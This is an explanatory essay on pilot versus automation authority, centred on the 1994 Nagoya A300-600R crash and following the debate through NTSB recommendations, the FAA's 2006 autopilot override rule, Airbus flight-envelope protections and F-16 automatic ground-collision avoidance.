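The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission read the same incidents differently. The triggers differed, but in each incident the stabilizer had moved against the crew's push and left them with a rapidly changing attitude and no time to understand it. This reading is more persuasive because an ill captain, a crew new to two-pilot cockpits and a crew who thought the autopilot was off all ended up in the same situation, which suggests that the peculiarities of each crew explain less than what the incidents had in common.

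### The manual's caution

Airbus put the caution in two parts of the A300-600 manual. It warned in the autopilot description that the automatic trim would keep working during an override, which could lead to a "hazardous situation" in landing and go-around modes. In the procedures chapter, it told crews who encountered abnormal behavior in those modes to check the autopilot's status and, if it was engaged, to disconnect it and take over. China Airlines added the warning to its own copy in April 1991, according to Taiwan's comments on the draft report.

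Immediately above the caution in the autopilot description, Airbus listed the forces needed to override the autopilot and explained that the override function protected the pilot against "abnormal behaviour". In the procedures chapter, it said that a pilot could override the autopilot if it failed, but called working against it "definitely not a normal procedure". The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission therefore found that the manual seemed both to recommend and to forbid an override. To a pilot, a faulty autopilot can feel the same as a working one in the wrong mode.

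The French investigators replied that the documents were "perfectly clear". They were partly right, since anyone who read both passages would find that the instruction was to disconnect. One more sentence could have removed the doubt by telling pilots to press the disconnect button first and override the autopilot only if that failed.

More seriously, the caution did not mention that the stabilizer would stay where it was after pilots disconnected the autopilot. Airbus addressed this on 5 May 1994, nine days after the accident, in a fax to all A300 and A310 operators. It told crews never to keep modifying the flight path through the controls with the autopilot connected, and to expect an out-of-trim aircraft if they disconnected after an override. The Nagoya crew had needed the second piece of advice once the first officer disconnected the autopilot.

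### Training on autopilot misuse

According to Airbus, after the Moscow incident Aeroformation, the company in France that trained pilots for Airbus, added a simulator exercise in which the instructor was to demonstrate autopilot misuse in a go-around. The Nagoya first officer took the course in October and November 1992, and the box for that exercise was marked on the instructor's check sheet. The French investigators took this as proof that he had performed the exercise. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission was more cautious because it could not find out how the instructor had presented it. The copy of the check sheet that the first officer received before the course did not include the exercise.

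The captain had trained a few months earlier in a Thai International Airways simulator, where China Airlines used an old check sheet that lacked the new exercise. China Airlines had contracted part of its training to Airbus, but the two companies had not clearly agreed on who would keep the training material up to date.

The Thai simulator, where the first officer did his periodic training, may have been worse than no practice. According to Taiwan, when a pilot overrode the simulator's autopilot, the simulated stabilizer moved in the direction of the pilot's push, whereas the aircraft's stabilizer moved against it. A pilot who tried an override in the simulator would have found that it worked. French and Taiwanese representatives agreed that the simulator did not reproduce the override in go-around mode, but the Commission could not determine whether this had affected the accident.

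China Airlines also used a technical report on the Moscow incident to train its crews. Neither Nagoya pilot attended that training, because neither had yet been assigned to the A300-600R, and the airline had no record of using reports on the other incidents. So the captain seems to have missed all of this training, and the first officer may have seen one demonstration about 18 months before the accident. A defender of the rule can fairly say that China Airlines never gave it a proper trial, because the airline failed to deliver the training properly. But an instruction has to be taught to every pilot who flies the type, including new ones, while a change to the flight control computers only has to be made once in each computer.

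### Service bulletin A300-22-6021

Airbus offered that change to China Airlines nine months before the accident in a service bulletin, a manufacturer's notice to airlines about an inspection or modification. New software for the two flight control computers on each A300-600 would make the existing disconnection by force also work in go-around mode above 400 feet. The Nagoya autopilots engaged well above that height, so the new software would have applied to the first officer's push.

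Airbus classed the bulletin as "Recommended", one step below "Mandatory". It described the advantages as operational benefits "and/or" passenger comfort, and listed the new disconnection alongside improvements such as better altitude-holding in heavy turbulence. Airbus advised airlines to do the work as soon as they had staff and facilities available, but the bulletin did not mention that three crews had nearly lost their aircraft.

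China Airlines received the service bulletin on 29 July 1993 and issued its own instruction on 1 September. The airline decided that the modification was not urgent. It could not modify the computers itself and would have to send them to Singapore, where the manufacturer's repair shop began doing the work in December. To avoid running short of spares, the airline decided to have each computer modified when it next needed repair.

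No computers broke down between the bulletin's issue and the accident, so China Airlines sent none for repair. It had sent four in 1991 and eight in 1992. Even at the 1992 rate, modifying the 12 computers in its six aircraft as they went for repair would have taken a year and a half. After Taiwan's aviation authority ordered prompt modification on 3 May 1994, the airline finished the whole fleet by 7 September.

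Flight International reported a claim by Taiwan's authority that Airbus had failed to notify customers of the modification. This can't be right as stated, since Taiwan's own comments on the draft report record that notice was received in July 1993. The authority's better complaint, which the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission shared, was that Airbus had not explained why the modification mattered. The French authorities ordered the modification in August 1994, after the accident, and gave airlines 24 months to comply. A US order that took effect that November allowed 60 days.

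### How far procedure and training can carry the load

Accident files contain only the occasions when the rule failed. Nobody counted the flights on which an A300 or A310 behaved unexpectedly, a pilot disconnected the autopilot and the aircraft landed safely, and there may have been a great many. The files therefore show what happens when crews do not follow the rule, but not how often they follow it. On these aircraft, an ordinary lapse led within half a minute to a condition that the crew did not recognise and that disconnecting the autopilot no longer corrected.

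The Commission doubted that more instruction could close that gap, arguing that people think less well under high stress and that routine training can only do so much to prepare a crew for functions they rarely use. Airbus may have made the problem harder by advising crews in its manual to keep hand flying to a minimum, especially around busy airports, and by describing the pilot's job as shifting from operator to monitor. Pilots still regularly disconnected the autopilot to land by hand, but they seldom practised doing it when surprised, while trying to rescue an approach.

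The French investigators, too, eventually sought design changes in addition to the rule. On 8 June 1994, six weeks after the accident, they recommended studying modifications that would make the autopilot disconnect when a pilot overrode it in landing or go-around mode, and making the resulting changes mandatory. They also wanted manuals and training for every aircraft type to stress disconnecting the autopilot when in doubt. The NTSB likewise asked for recurrent training and redesign. It considered the 400-foot limit inadequate because it thought a stabilizer could still run to its stop in the time left before landing.

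Current guidance for pilots still includes versions of this rule. Airbus's Golden Rules for Pilots include taking action if things do not go as expected, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2022 circular on flightpath management recommends that airlines train pilots to move from automatic to manual flight. Airbus's version is a little looser than the old caution because it allows a crew to step down to a simpler automatic mode before taking over by hand. That is reasonable when there is time, but at Nagoya the stabilizer was already near its limit while the crew was still trying to change modes.

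## The view that a pilot's force on the controls should always prevail

A rule that tells pilots to press a button before they push the column fails whenever a pilot pushes first. On the alternative view, a firm push or pull should by itself override the autopilot in every mode and at every height, and the pilot should not have to know which mode is active.

### Responsibility and command

The argument begins with responsibility for the flight's safety, which US regulations assign to the pilot in command along with almost unlimited authority to protect it. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, treated the pilot's responsibility and authority as an axiom and worked out what it required of designers. He reasoned that pilots must be involved in an operation to command it, and that they need information to stay involved.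 They must also be able to monitor the automation, which they can do only if it behaves predictably.

Billings's second premise was that designers cannot foresee everything. He pointed to the United Airlines DC-10 that crash-landed at Sioux City in 1989 after an engine failed catastrophically, and to a United 747 that lost a cargo door the same year. Automation can fail in equally surprising ways. People are imperfect sensors and decision-makers, as Billings conceded, but they can reason under uncertainty and by analogy when a problem is new. A designer who gives the automation final authority has to predict every situation in which it should override the pilot.

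Billings concluded that automatic control should have limited authority and should never become "insubordinate". It should not be able to cause a stall, an overspeed or contact with the ground unless the pilot explicitly instructs it to. One of his examples was an engine controller that cut its engine to idle when it detected an overspeed, whether or not the other engines were still running. The crew could not disable this feature.

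He would have let designers stop a pilot from exceeding normal limits if they had "truly compelling reasons", so he did not hold that the pilot should always prevail. He supported leaving pilots the choice by citing a crew that banked a new wide-body airliner by 50° to avoid a collision, and several pilots who exceeded the legal load limits and nearly always recovered the aircraft, though with damage. These cases show that exceeding a limit can save a flight, but not how often a firm limit would have saved one.

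Boeing's stated flight-deck philosophy likewise makes the pilot the final authority for the operation of the aeroplane and treats automation as an aid. Billings had close contact with people who held this view. The reviewers he thanked included two people from Boeing, two from the Air Line Pilots Association (a North American pilots' union), one from Douglas Aircraft and John Lauber of the NTSB, but nobody from Airbus.

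Pilots' organisations tend to base their arguments on their members' role as the last resort. Dave McKenney, a United Airlines captain and his union's director of pilot training programs, said at a session reported by the Flight Safety Foundation that the industry had relied on pilots to step in when an automated system failed, so they had to be able to predict what the system was doing. A commentator in the Honourable Company of Air Pilots' *The Future Flight Deck* also supported human-centred automation and quoted Billings on the need for simplicity.

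Airbus could fairly reply that a pilot with a reliable disconnect button is already in command, so the case for letting force on the column override the autopilot also depends on what pilots do when they are surprised. FlightGlobal described pilots who had delegated control to the automation but still felt responsible for the flight and were confident that they could take control back on demand. For a pilot with a hand already on the column, pushing it is the most natural way to do that.

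### The NTSB's letter of August 1994

The NTSB wrote to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the A300 and A310 four months after Nagoya, without waiting for the Japanese report. Lauber and three other board members approved the letter. The board had compared the Airbus autopilots with those on Boeing and Douglas airliners and considered them "significantly different".

According to the NTSB, pilots of Boeing and Douglas aircraft could disconnect the autopilot by applying force to the column, using the trim switch or trimming manually. Some autopilots also disconnected when the pilot and autopilot commanded different elevator positions. Others had cutout switches that stopped the electric trim when a pilot moved the column against it. Many aircraft had further protection, such as a horn that sounded when the stabilizer moved, or an autopilot that could not trim nose-up in go-around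 mode. The board did not suggest that every type had all of these features. It said the disconnect and warning systems worked at any height, including in landing and go-around modes.

The cutout switches would have dealt with the problem at Nagoya even if the autopilots had stayed on. The first officer's force there prevailed over the elevators but not over the stabilizer. So the view that a pilot's force should always prevail has to apply to all of the pitch control.

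The NTSB made three recommendations to the FAA:

- **A-94-164:** require immediate and recurrent training on the hazard of countering the autopilot by hand in landing or go-around mode.
- **A-94-165:** review the autopilot logic and require changes, as necessary, so that a specified input to the flight controls or trim system disconnects the autopilot at any height and in any mode.
- **A-94-166:** require an alert that pilots will notice whenever the stabilizer is moving, whatever commanded the movement.

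The board reasoned that one failure, omission or slow reaction should not be enough to destroy an aircraft. It thought the accident would probably not have happened if the autopilot had disconnected when the first officer pushed on the controls, or if the crew had received an alert about the stabilizer.

The evidence is better for disconnection than for an alert. To move the elevators as he did, the first officer had to push with more force than it took to disconnect the autopilot in most other modes. If the same threshold had applied in go-around mode, his push would probably have disconnected the autopilots almost at once, while the stabilizer was still near its original setting. An alert would have worked only if one of the pilots had understood it.

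Airbus had told the NTSB that the older A300 models did not need the modification it had designed for the A300-600, because their performance, go-around control laws and trim warnings were different. The NTSB was not sure and asked the FAA to examine every A300 and A310 model. The best evidence for its concern, which its letter did not mention, was that the aircraft that pitched up at Helsinki in 1989 was one of these older models. The board was also trying to confirm a report of a similar event in 1987, on an Eastern Airlines A300 approaching Atlanta.

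### What the authorities made compulsory

After the accident, the authorities in Taiwan, France and the United States made Airbus's 1993 service bulletin for the A300-600 compulsory. Airbus had issued a similar bulletin for the A310.

This gave the NTSB only part of what it wanted, because the bulletin's 400-foot limit remained. The board had also asked for a stabilizer alert, and it already knew about the bulletin when it did so.

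Taiwan's comments on the Japanese report contain an odd argument for going further. They describe a training simulator whose stabilizer moved with the pilot's push. The simulator copied the A300-600 poorly, but its behavior was close to what supporters of this view think the aircraft should have done.

### Overriding becomes a normal event

The 1994 orders applied to particular aircraft. When the Nagoya aircraft crashed, US certification staff were still using the FAA's *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1968) as general guidance on approving autopilots. That guidance stayed in force until July 2006.

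An FAA human factors team published a study of the wider problem, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, in June 1996. The study found weaknesses in how crews managed automation and kept track of what it was doing. The FAA (1997) then asked its rulemaking advisory committee to update the autopilot rule and harmonise it with the European one. The agency proposed new text in August 2004, and the updated rule took effect in May 2006, 12 years after the accident.

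Paragraph (l) of the new rule, 14 CFR 25.1329, prohibits the autopilot from creating "a potential hazard" when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls. Paragraph (m) applies the same standard to autothrust and adds that pilots must be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force.

The main dispute was over whether an override is a normal event. If it is, designers have to meet the FAA's stricter limit on transients. Under normal conditions, disconnecting an autopilot may cause no more than a minor transient, which is well within the crew's ability to handle. Under rarer or abnormal conditions, the FAA tolerates a significant transient, which may cause non-fatal injuries on board.

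Dassault Aviation, the French manufacturer of business jets, objected to calling it normal for a pilot to override the autopilot. Its comments appear in the preamble to the rule, the Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006). Dassault supported reasonable and feasible protection against overrides, but stressed that the pilot in command has primary responsibility for operating the system properly, which requires knowing the system and following the right procedures.

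Dassault and Billings both started from the premise that the pilot is responsible. Billings concluded that designers are therefore obliged to keep the pilot in command, while Dassault concluded that pilots are obliged to learn how the autopilot works. The premise is compatible with both conclusions, so it isn't enough to choose between them.

The FAA replied that flight guidance systems had flown safely for millions of hours, but that several accidents and incidents in the previous 15 years had begun with a pilot overriding an engaged system. Pilots did not always disconnect the system first, as their training required. Some needed to manoeuvre at once, for example to avoid other traffic, and some wanted to "assist" an autopilot that they thought was performing badly. The agency held that the result of overriding the system had to be safe in either case.

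This principle is more modest than the one Billings and Boeing began with, and easier to defend. The FAA only had to show that pilots will sometimes override the autopilot and that designers can make doing so survivable, not that those pilots are usually right or should have final authority.

### How hard a pilot has to push

In its compliance guidance, circular AC 25.1329-1C, the Federal Aviation Administration recommends that an autopilot disconnect when the crew applies a "significant" override force, meaning one consistent with an intention to overpower the autopilot. Either pilot may apply the force, or both together. The autopilot should not disconnect when a pilot gently bumps the column while getting into the seat.

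The FAA's only figure is the 25 pounds mentioned earlier, which applies outside the approach. For certain approach, landing and go-around operations, the FAA has accepted higher forces to reduce nuisance disconnections, but it does not specify how high. The modified A300-600's threshold of 33 pounds (15 kilograms) therefore does not clearly conflict with what the FAA has accepted. The FAA also says that the forces for a sidestick may differ.

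A pilot can push steadily without reaching the threshold. Under FAA guidance, such a push must not create a potential hazard either. The FAA gives the example of automatic trim that runs against the pilot's override, so that the aircraft would move unacceptably once the autopilot disconnected.

The size of the gap depends on how much force disconnects the autopilot and how much lets the pilot move the elevator against it. If the autopilot disconnects at the lower force, as it did on a push in most A300-600 modes, it is off before the pilot can move the elevator, and the two have little chance to work against each other. If disconnecting it takes more force than moving the elevator, the pilot can be moving the elevator while the autopilot is still on and the trim may be running. In the Nagoya aircraft's go-around mode, no amount of force on the controls would disconnect the autopilot.

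The FAA also lets manufacturers choose an autopilot that never disconnects under force, if overriding it creates no potential hazard, whether the pilot maintains the force or abruptly releases it. The FAA means small, slow forces as well as sudden ones, including accidental pushes and deliberate attempts to help the autopilot. The requirement on transients also applies if the pilot then disconnects the autopilot by hand.

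For this kind of design, the FAA accepts that a manufacturer may reduce the hazard with a suitable alert and a crew procedure. This is partly consistent with the disconnect-first view, because a manufacturer could in principle keep an autopilot that resists the pilot, add a warning and tell crews to press the disconnect button. Certification staff might not accept this for a stabilizer that runs to its limit, but the guidance does not plainly rule it out. The circular is also not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another way to satisfy the rule.

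### The Nagoya design under the current rule

The FAA could accept some features of the A300-600's go-around mode. The table compares the features that mattered at Nagoya with the current US rule and guidance.

| Feature of the Nagoya aircraft | Current US position |
|---|---|
| No force on the column would disconnect the autopilots in go-around mode | Acceptable if overriding creates no potential hazard |
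| Automatic trim moved the stabilizer against a sustained push, almost to its limit | Unacceptable, because it creates a potential hazard during an override |
| The pilots' trim switch did nothing while an autopilot was on | Acceptable, because it avoids a transient |
| Alpha floor added thrust automatically, which raised the nose | Automatic engagement may be acceptable, but should not cause large, unexpected changes in pitch |

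The only feature clearly excluded is therefore automatic trim that works against the pilot. A manufacturer could remove it by making the autopilot disconnect or by stopping the trim. The NTSB had asked for more. Its second recommendation would have required the autopilot to disconnect in every mode and would have let the trim switch trigger the disconnection too.

The limit on transients might not have caught the Nagoya design by itself. The nose went down slightly when the first officer disconnected the autopilots, and the violent pitch-up came only later. An evaluator who looked only at the moment of disconnection could have judged the transient minor. Paragraph (l) covers the more dangerous part, which was the gradual loss of nose-down control while the autopilots were still on. (The FAA also recommends alerting the crew to a badly out-of-trim aircraft before the autopilot disconnects.)

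The fourth row matters because a firm push cannot undo a thrust increase. Under the circular, a pilot should be able to override autothrust by moving the thrust levers with one hand, and the system's response should not abruptly change the pitch. The Nagoya captain pulled the levers back against alpha floor, but too late to help much.

### Which aircraft have to comply

The 2006 rule applies to new designs and to some changes to existing ones. If a manufacturer changes only the flight guidance system, the FAA may treat the change as significant only when it adds a substantially new function. Even then, the manufacturer need not comply with a particular paragraph if it shows that doing so would be impractical. An older aircraft type can therefore receive updated autopilot software without meeting paragraph (l).

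According to the Federal Register, the FAA's rule would pay for itself if it prevented seven accidents over 34 years, but the agency admitted it was not certain that the new requirements would have prevented earlier accidents. It expected manufacturers of smaller jets to bear the costs, and it justified the rule partly by the spread of sophisticated autopilots to business aircraft.

The FAA may revise its definition of a significant change, as a committee advising it on altered aircraft has recommended. The committee began a further set of 28 recommendations, published by the FAA (2026), by asking for a definition of a "product level change". The definitions the FAA adopts will affect how many modified aircraft have to meet the override rule.

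The European Aviation Safety Agency's *Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) proposed matching amendments to the agency's own rule and guidance for large aeroplanes. The FAA acknowledged that some terms differed between the US and European texts but considered their effect identical. A manufacturer seeking both US and European approval should therefore face essentially the same standard, which was one purpose of the rewrite.

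The US circular has changed little on this point. In Change 1, issued in May 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) removed references to an obsolete landing system and updated the term for the pilot who is not flying, but did not change the pages on override. The circular remains active as FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014). Older airliners that the circular does not cover can keep their originally approved autopilot logic unless an authority orders a change to that type, as the French and US authorities did after the Nagoya crash.

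## The view that the machine should sometimes be able to refuse the pilot

The US override rule deals with autopilots, which a pilot can always switch off, but on Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners some automatic limits stay in force even when the pilot is flying by hand. The sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers do not carry out commands that would exceed certain limits, however hard the pilot pulls. Other systems go further and start a manoeuvre the pilot has not asked for. Supporters of both kinds of system argue that in some emergencies a pilot should not be able to overpower the system.

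### Airbus's case for hard limits

A crew that meets a sudden downdraught close to the ground, or sees a hill ahead, immediately needs all the lift the wing can produce. On a conventional aircraft, the pilot has to pull back until the wing is nearly stalled and then stop, guided by a stall warning or a vibrating column. Pulling too gently reduces the climb, while pulling too hard stalls the wing or, at higher speeds, overloads the structure.

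Airbus lets the pilot pull the sidestick straight back to its stop and hold it there, while the computers keep the angle of attack just below the stall. With the flaps retracted, they also keep the load within 2.5 times the aircraft's weight. A frightened pilot can therefore get close to the aircraft's maximum performance with one crude movement.

The argument for letting the machine refuse the pilot is strong for stalls because neither the pilot nor the designer wants one. A pilot who pulls fully back to clear a hill is trying to climb, so a limit that prevents a stall overrides the pilot's input without opposing the pilot's goal. An authority conflict arises only if the pilot needs to exceed the limit or the computers set it in the wrong place.

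The case for letting the machine refuse the pilot is weaker for structural loads. Certification rules require an airliner's structure to survive one and a half times its limit load, so a pilot held at 2.5 g cannot use strength that the aircraft almost certainly has. Billings's examples of crews who exceeded the load limits and recovered are evidence against Airbus's load limit. His example of a crew that banked 50° to avoid a collision is not evidence against Airbus's design, because the A320 allows up to 67°. Accident records mostly leave out the successes, as they do for the disconnect-first rule.

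### From stick position to limited command

In ordinary flight, an A320 pilot uses the sidestick to command a load factor. With the stick centred, the computers hold 1 g, which keeps the aircraft roughly on its present path. If the pilot pulls back, the computers move the elevators until the measured load factor matches the command, and then trim the stabilizer.

As the aircraft slows, it needs a higher angle of attack to produce the same lift. Once the angle passes a threshold, α_prot, the computers switch to angle-of-attack protection, and the stick position becomes a request for an angle of attack:

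α_command = α_prot + k(α_max − α_prot)

Here k is the fraction of full backward travel, from 0 with the stick released to 1 at the stop, and α_max is a fixed maximum below the stall. Suppose α_prot is 12°, α_max is 15° and the wing stalls at 17°. The pilot then commands 13.5° by pulling the stick halfway back and 15° by pulling it fully back. The pilot cannot command 16° because no stick position corresponds to it.

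The computers control the elevators to reach the requested angle of attack. If a gust pushes the angle above 15°, they lower the nose even though the pilot is holding the stick fully back. They also stop trimming nose-up in this mode, which avoids the kind of trim error that occurred at Nagoya. Pushing the stick forward returns the aircraft to the ordinary control law. A pilot cannot override the protection by pulling harder on the stick, but can remove it by switching off some of the computers that supply its data.

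Boeing chose soft limits for the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner. As the aircraft slows below a minimum manoeuvring speed, the control column becomes heavier and the trim switch no longer relieves the force. Past about 35° of bank, the control wheel pushes back towards a shallower angle. The pilot can override either limit by pulling or turning harder, even to the point of a stall.

A soft limit, which the pilot can override with extra force, allows for emergencies that the designers did not foresee. But it relies on the pilot to notice the extra force and think about it, which is hard for someone who has just seen a hill ahead. Some crews have pulled back against stick pushers, which push the control column forward when the aircraft is near a stall.

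### Iberia 1456 at Bilbao, 7 February 2001

An Iberia A320 with 143 people on board was landing at Bilbao, in northern Spain, in gusty wind. FlightGlobal reported that the aircraft met an updraught at 200 feet, which raised its airspeed, and that the crew lowered the nose to compensate. At about 50 feet a downdraught hit the aircraft, its airspeed fell and a sink-rate warning sounded. The pilots pulled back to go around, but the protection lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the runway too hard to climb away and was badly damaged, but nobody was killed.

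Spanish investigators attributed the accident to the protection, which prevented the aircraft from pitching up and flaring. Their stated cause, quoted in Wikipedia's *Iberia Airlines Flight 1456*, was that the protection had been triggered by a particular combination of vertical gusts, windshear and simultaneous inputs on both sidesticks, which the designers had not considered. *A320, Bilbao Spain, 2001*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, also attributes the activation to the design criteria rather than a fault.

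The problem lay in the test for entering the protection. According to RVS's *IB 1456 hard landing, A320, Bilbao airport, Spain, February 2001*, a page by a German university research group, the test included how fast the angle of attack was changing as well as the angle itself. In simplified form, the computers switched when

α + τ × (rate of change of α) > α_prot

where τ is a fixed time. The rate term makes sense if the angle is climbing steadily towards a stall, because it starts the protection early. But a gust can raise the angle quickly for a moment and then die away. With the illustrative threshold of 12° and τ of one second, an aircraft at 8° would trip the protection if a gust were raising its angle of attack by 5° per second, although it might never have got near 12°.

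Airbus removed the rate term from the test, and the authorities made the software change mandatory. FlightGlobal noted that this was the second time Airbus had modified this protection on the A320 and A319. The change freed pilots from premature intervention in gusts, but they still could not pull past the maximum angle of attack, which stayed the same. *Accident of an Iberia Airbus A 320 in Bilbao*, which the journalist Tim van Beveren published soon after the announcement, is therefore only partly right to present the change as a move to increase pilots' authority over automation.

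The Bilbao accident supports Billings's premise that designers cannot foresee everything, but whether it supports his conclusion is less clear. If the computers had entered the protection only near a real stall, the hard limit would probably not have stopped the flare, so the accident is better evidence against a badly placed limit than against hard limits in general. At 50 feet, though, the crew could not tell whether the limit was badly placed, and they could not override it.

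### US Airways 1549 on the Hudson, 15 January 2009

US Airways 1549, also an A320, lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of geese near New York. The captain ditched it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. In the last 150 feet of the descent, the aircraft was slow enough to activate the protection. The captain gradually pulled the sidestick back below 100 feet and had it on its aft stop for the last 50.

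The nose rose less than one might expect from a full pull. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, an account of the accident written to teach its lessons, the protection "inhibited the flare". The angle of attack went from about 8° to about 13°, and the aircraft touched down at roughly 125 knots.

The aircraft stopped short of α_max, even with the stick fully back, because of damping that the equation above leaves out. An aircraft that holds a constant angle of attack tends to trade height for speed and back again in long, slow swoops. Airbus added damping to the protection to suppress them, but the damping also weakens some of the pilot's nose-up commands.

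The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) found that training on how the protection can reduce the effect of sidestick inputs would help pilots understand the aircraft's pitch response. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require Airbus operators to teach this in ground school, but it did not ask Airbus to change the control law.

Both sides can cite this flight. With no engines and very little time, the captain pulled fully back and did not stall, as Airbus's argument describes. But he also got less nose-up pitch than the wing could have provided, when a softer touchdown mattered most. Nobody knows how he would have flown an unprotected aircraft at that speed. A perfect pull would have given a softer touchdown than the protection allowed, but a slightly excessive one could have dropped the aircraft into the river.

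### The argument for letting a machine take over

Hard limits restrain a pilot's actions but don't help when the pilot fails to act. The engineers Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan argued in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (2012) that safety sometimes requires a machine to take control without a human command, even though the usual principles of human-centred automation forbid this.

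They separated two situations, using cars as examples. In the first, the person fails to do something necessary, such as braking when the car ahead brakes hard. In the second, the person does something dangerous, such as moving into a lane that a faster car is about to occupy. In both situations, the computer can either warn the person or act, by braking in the first and blocking the steering in the second.

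Let d be the probability that the computer recognises a real danger, n the probability that it correctly recognises the driver's inaction, and r the probability that the driver responds properly to a warning. If the two recognition tasks fail independently, then

chance that a warning prevents the crash = d × n × r

chance that automatic braking prevents it = d × n

Since r cannot exceed 1, braking is at least as good as warning, and better if drivers sometimes ignore the warning or react too late. The same reasoning favours a hard block on the steering over a soft one, because a soft block works only if the driver gives up the manoeuvre on feeling the resistance.

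False alarms are an argument against automatic action. A computer that misreads a safe road is as likely to warn needlessly as to brake needlessly, but needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. A mistaken hard block prevents a safe lane change, while a soft block lets the driver override it by steering.

Inagaki and Sheridan also questioned Billings's starting premise, which linked responsibility to authority. They argued that if an emergency leaves too little time for anyone to respond, it may be unwise to hold the operator responsible merely because the designers gave the operator all the authority. Their point applies to the captain at Nagoya, who had the authority to trim the aircraft but did not understand what was wrong with it.

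Earlier simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues complicated the case. Drivers who disregarded warnings crashed more often than drivers who had automatic protection, though the computer in those tests never made a mistake. The drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a system that prevented them from changing lanes. Inagaki and Sheridan suggested that people may tolerate a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resent one that stops them from doing what they want. Airline pilots may differ from drivers, but the distinction fits the history of aircraft systems quite well.

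### Comparing the losses

Inagaki and Sheridan calculated probabilities and discussed the losses from error in words. Combining the two gives a simple rule for a conflict. Suppose the pilot and the machine disagree and exactly one is right. Let p_M be the probability that the machine is wrong and p_P the probability that the pilot is wrong. Let L_M be the extra loss from obeying the machine when it is wrong, and L_P the extra loss from obeying the pilot when the pilot is wrong.

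If the machine always prevails in such conflicts, the expected loss is p_M × L_M. If the pilot always prevails, it is p_P × L_P. The machine should therefore prevail when

p_M × L_M < p_P × L_P

Because one of them must be right, p_P = 1 − p_M, and the condition becomes

p_M < L_P / (L_M + L_P)

If obeying a mistaken pilot does as much harm as overriding a correct one, the machine should override the pilot only when it is right in more than half of their conflicts. If obeying a mistaken pilot does five times as much harm, the machine should override the pilot even if it is right in only one conflict in six.

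These probabilities apply only to conflicts, and they depend on both how often pilots make the mistake and how good the sensors are. In an illustrative case, out of 10,000 hard pulls on the controls near the ground, 100 would stall the aircraft and 9,900 would be harmless. The computer detects 99 of the 100 dangerous pulls. Obeying the pilot on a dangerous pull causes 100 units of harm, while wrongly blocking a harmless one causes a hard landing, which counts as 20 units.

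The table varies the share of harmless pulls that the computer wrongly blocks. For the soft limit, it assumes that 80% of mistaken pilots back off when they feel the resistance, and that 90% of those who are right push through it. The table omits the one undetected stall because it adds the same loss to every column.

| Harmless pulls wrongly blocked | Chance that the machine is wrong in a conflict | Loss with a hard limit | Loss with no limit | Loss with a soft limit |
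|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 200 | 9,900 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 50% | 2,000 | 9,900 | 2,200 |
| 5% | 83% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 3,000 |
| 10% | 91% | 19,800 | 9,900 | 4,000 |

A hard limit is by far the best option when the sensors are good. At a false-alarm rate of 5% it is no better than having no limit, and at 10% it is twice as bad as having none. Missed stalls matter far less than false alarms. If the computer caught only 90 of the 100 dangerous pulls, the break-even false-alarm rate would fall from 5% to about 4.5%.

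Pilot skill changes the answer more. If only 10 pulls in 10,000 would cause a stall, the hard limit breaks even at a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. A limit that overrules pilots who seldom make mistakes therefore needs very reliable sensors.

The last column suggests that Airbus and Boeing really differ over how many mistaken pilots would heed the resistance of a soft limit. A soft limit does well if most of them do. If only one in ten did, the loss would be about 8,900 units even with the best sensors in the table, hardly better than having no limit. With its argument about a frightened pilot, Airbus is in effect claiming that few would heed it.

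The table treats each false alarm as an independent random event, which makes the machine look better than it should. A damaged sensor can give the same wrong reading for the rest of the flight, and protection that acts on this false data may block the pilot repeatedly, even if the fleet's average reliability is high.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn or become too absorbed in a target. The US Air Force has used an automatic system on the F-16 since 2014 to prevent these crashes. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g at the last moment the manoeuvre will still work.

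The system is acceptable because it acts so late. An alert pilot who intended to pull up would normally have done so by then, so a pilot who has not is probably unconscious, disoriented or distracted. A warning has to come sooner to give the pilot time to react. Earlier F-16 warning systems therefore went off early and often, and pilots found them a nuisance.

Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that supplies its combat aircraft, ranks the requirements for automatic ground collision avoidance as first, do no harm; second, do not interfere with the pilot; and third, prevent collisions. The paper *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* similarly ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) proposes a strict mathematical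 definition of "nuisance-free". Among other conditions, an activation qualifies only if the escape takes at least one control to its maximum.

The loss comparison alone doesn't explain this ranking, because it leaves out how pilots respond to false alarms. A needless pull-up in training usually spoils one manoeuvre, while a missed one can kill someone, so on that comparison the designers could apparently have tolerated many false alarms. But test pilots' trust in the system depended partly on its not interrupting them, and it can't save anyone if pilots switch it off. One pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep counted three nuisance activations in 1,000 hours and also mentioned complaints about strafing runs, in which pilots deliberately dive at the ground.

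The pilot can override the system. On an earlier experimental F-16, the test team at first let the pilot override it completely at any time, because pilots insisted on having final authority. Flight tests showed that an override lasting 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet of height, enough to take the aircraft below its intended minimum. The team then locked out the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during the recovery, which prevented accidental interference. The pilot could still pull harder, up to the angle-of-attack limit, and could cancel the manoeuvre with a paddle switch on the stick, much as an airline pilot can turn off the autopilot with the disconnect button.

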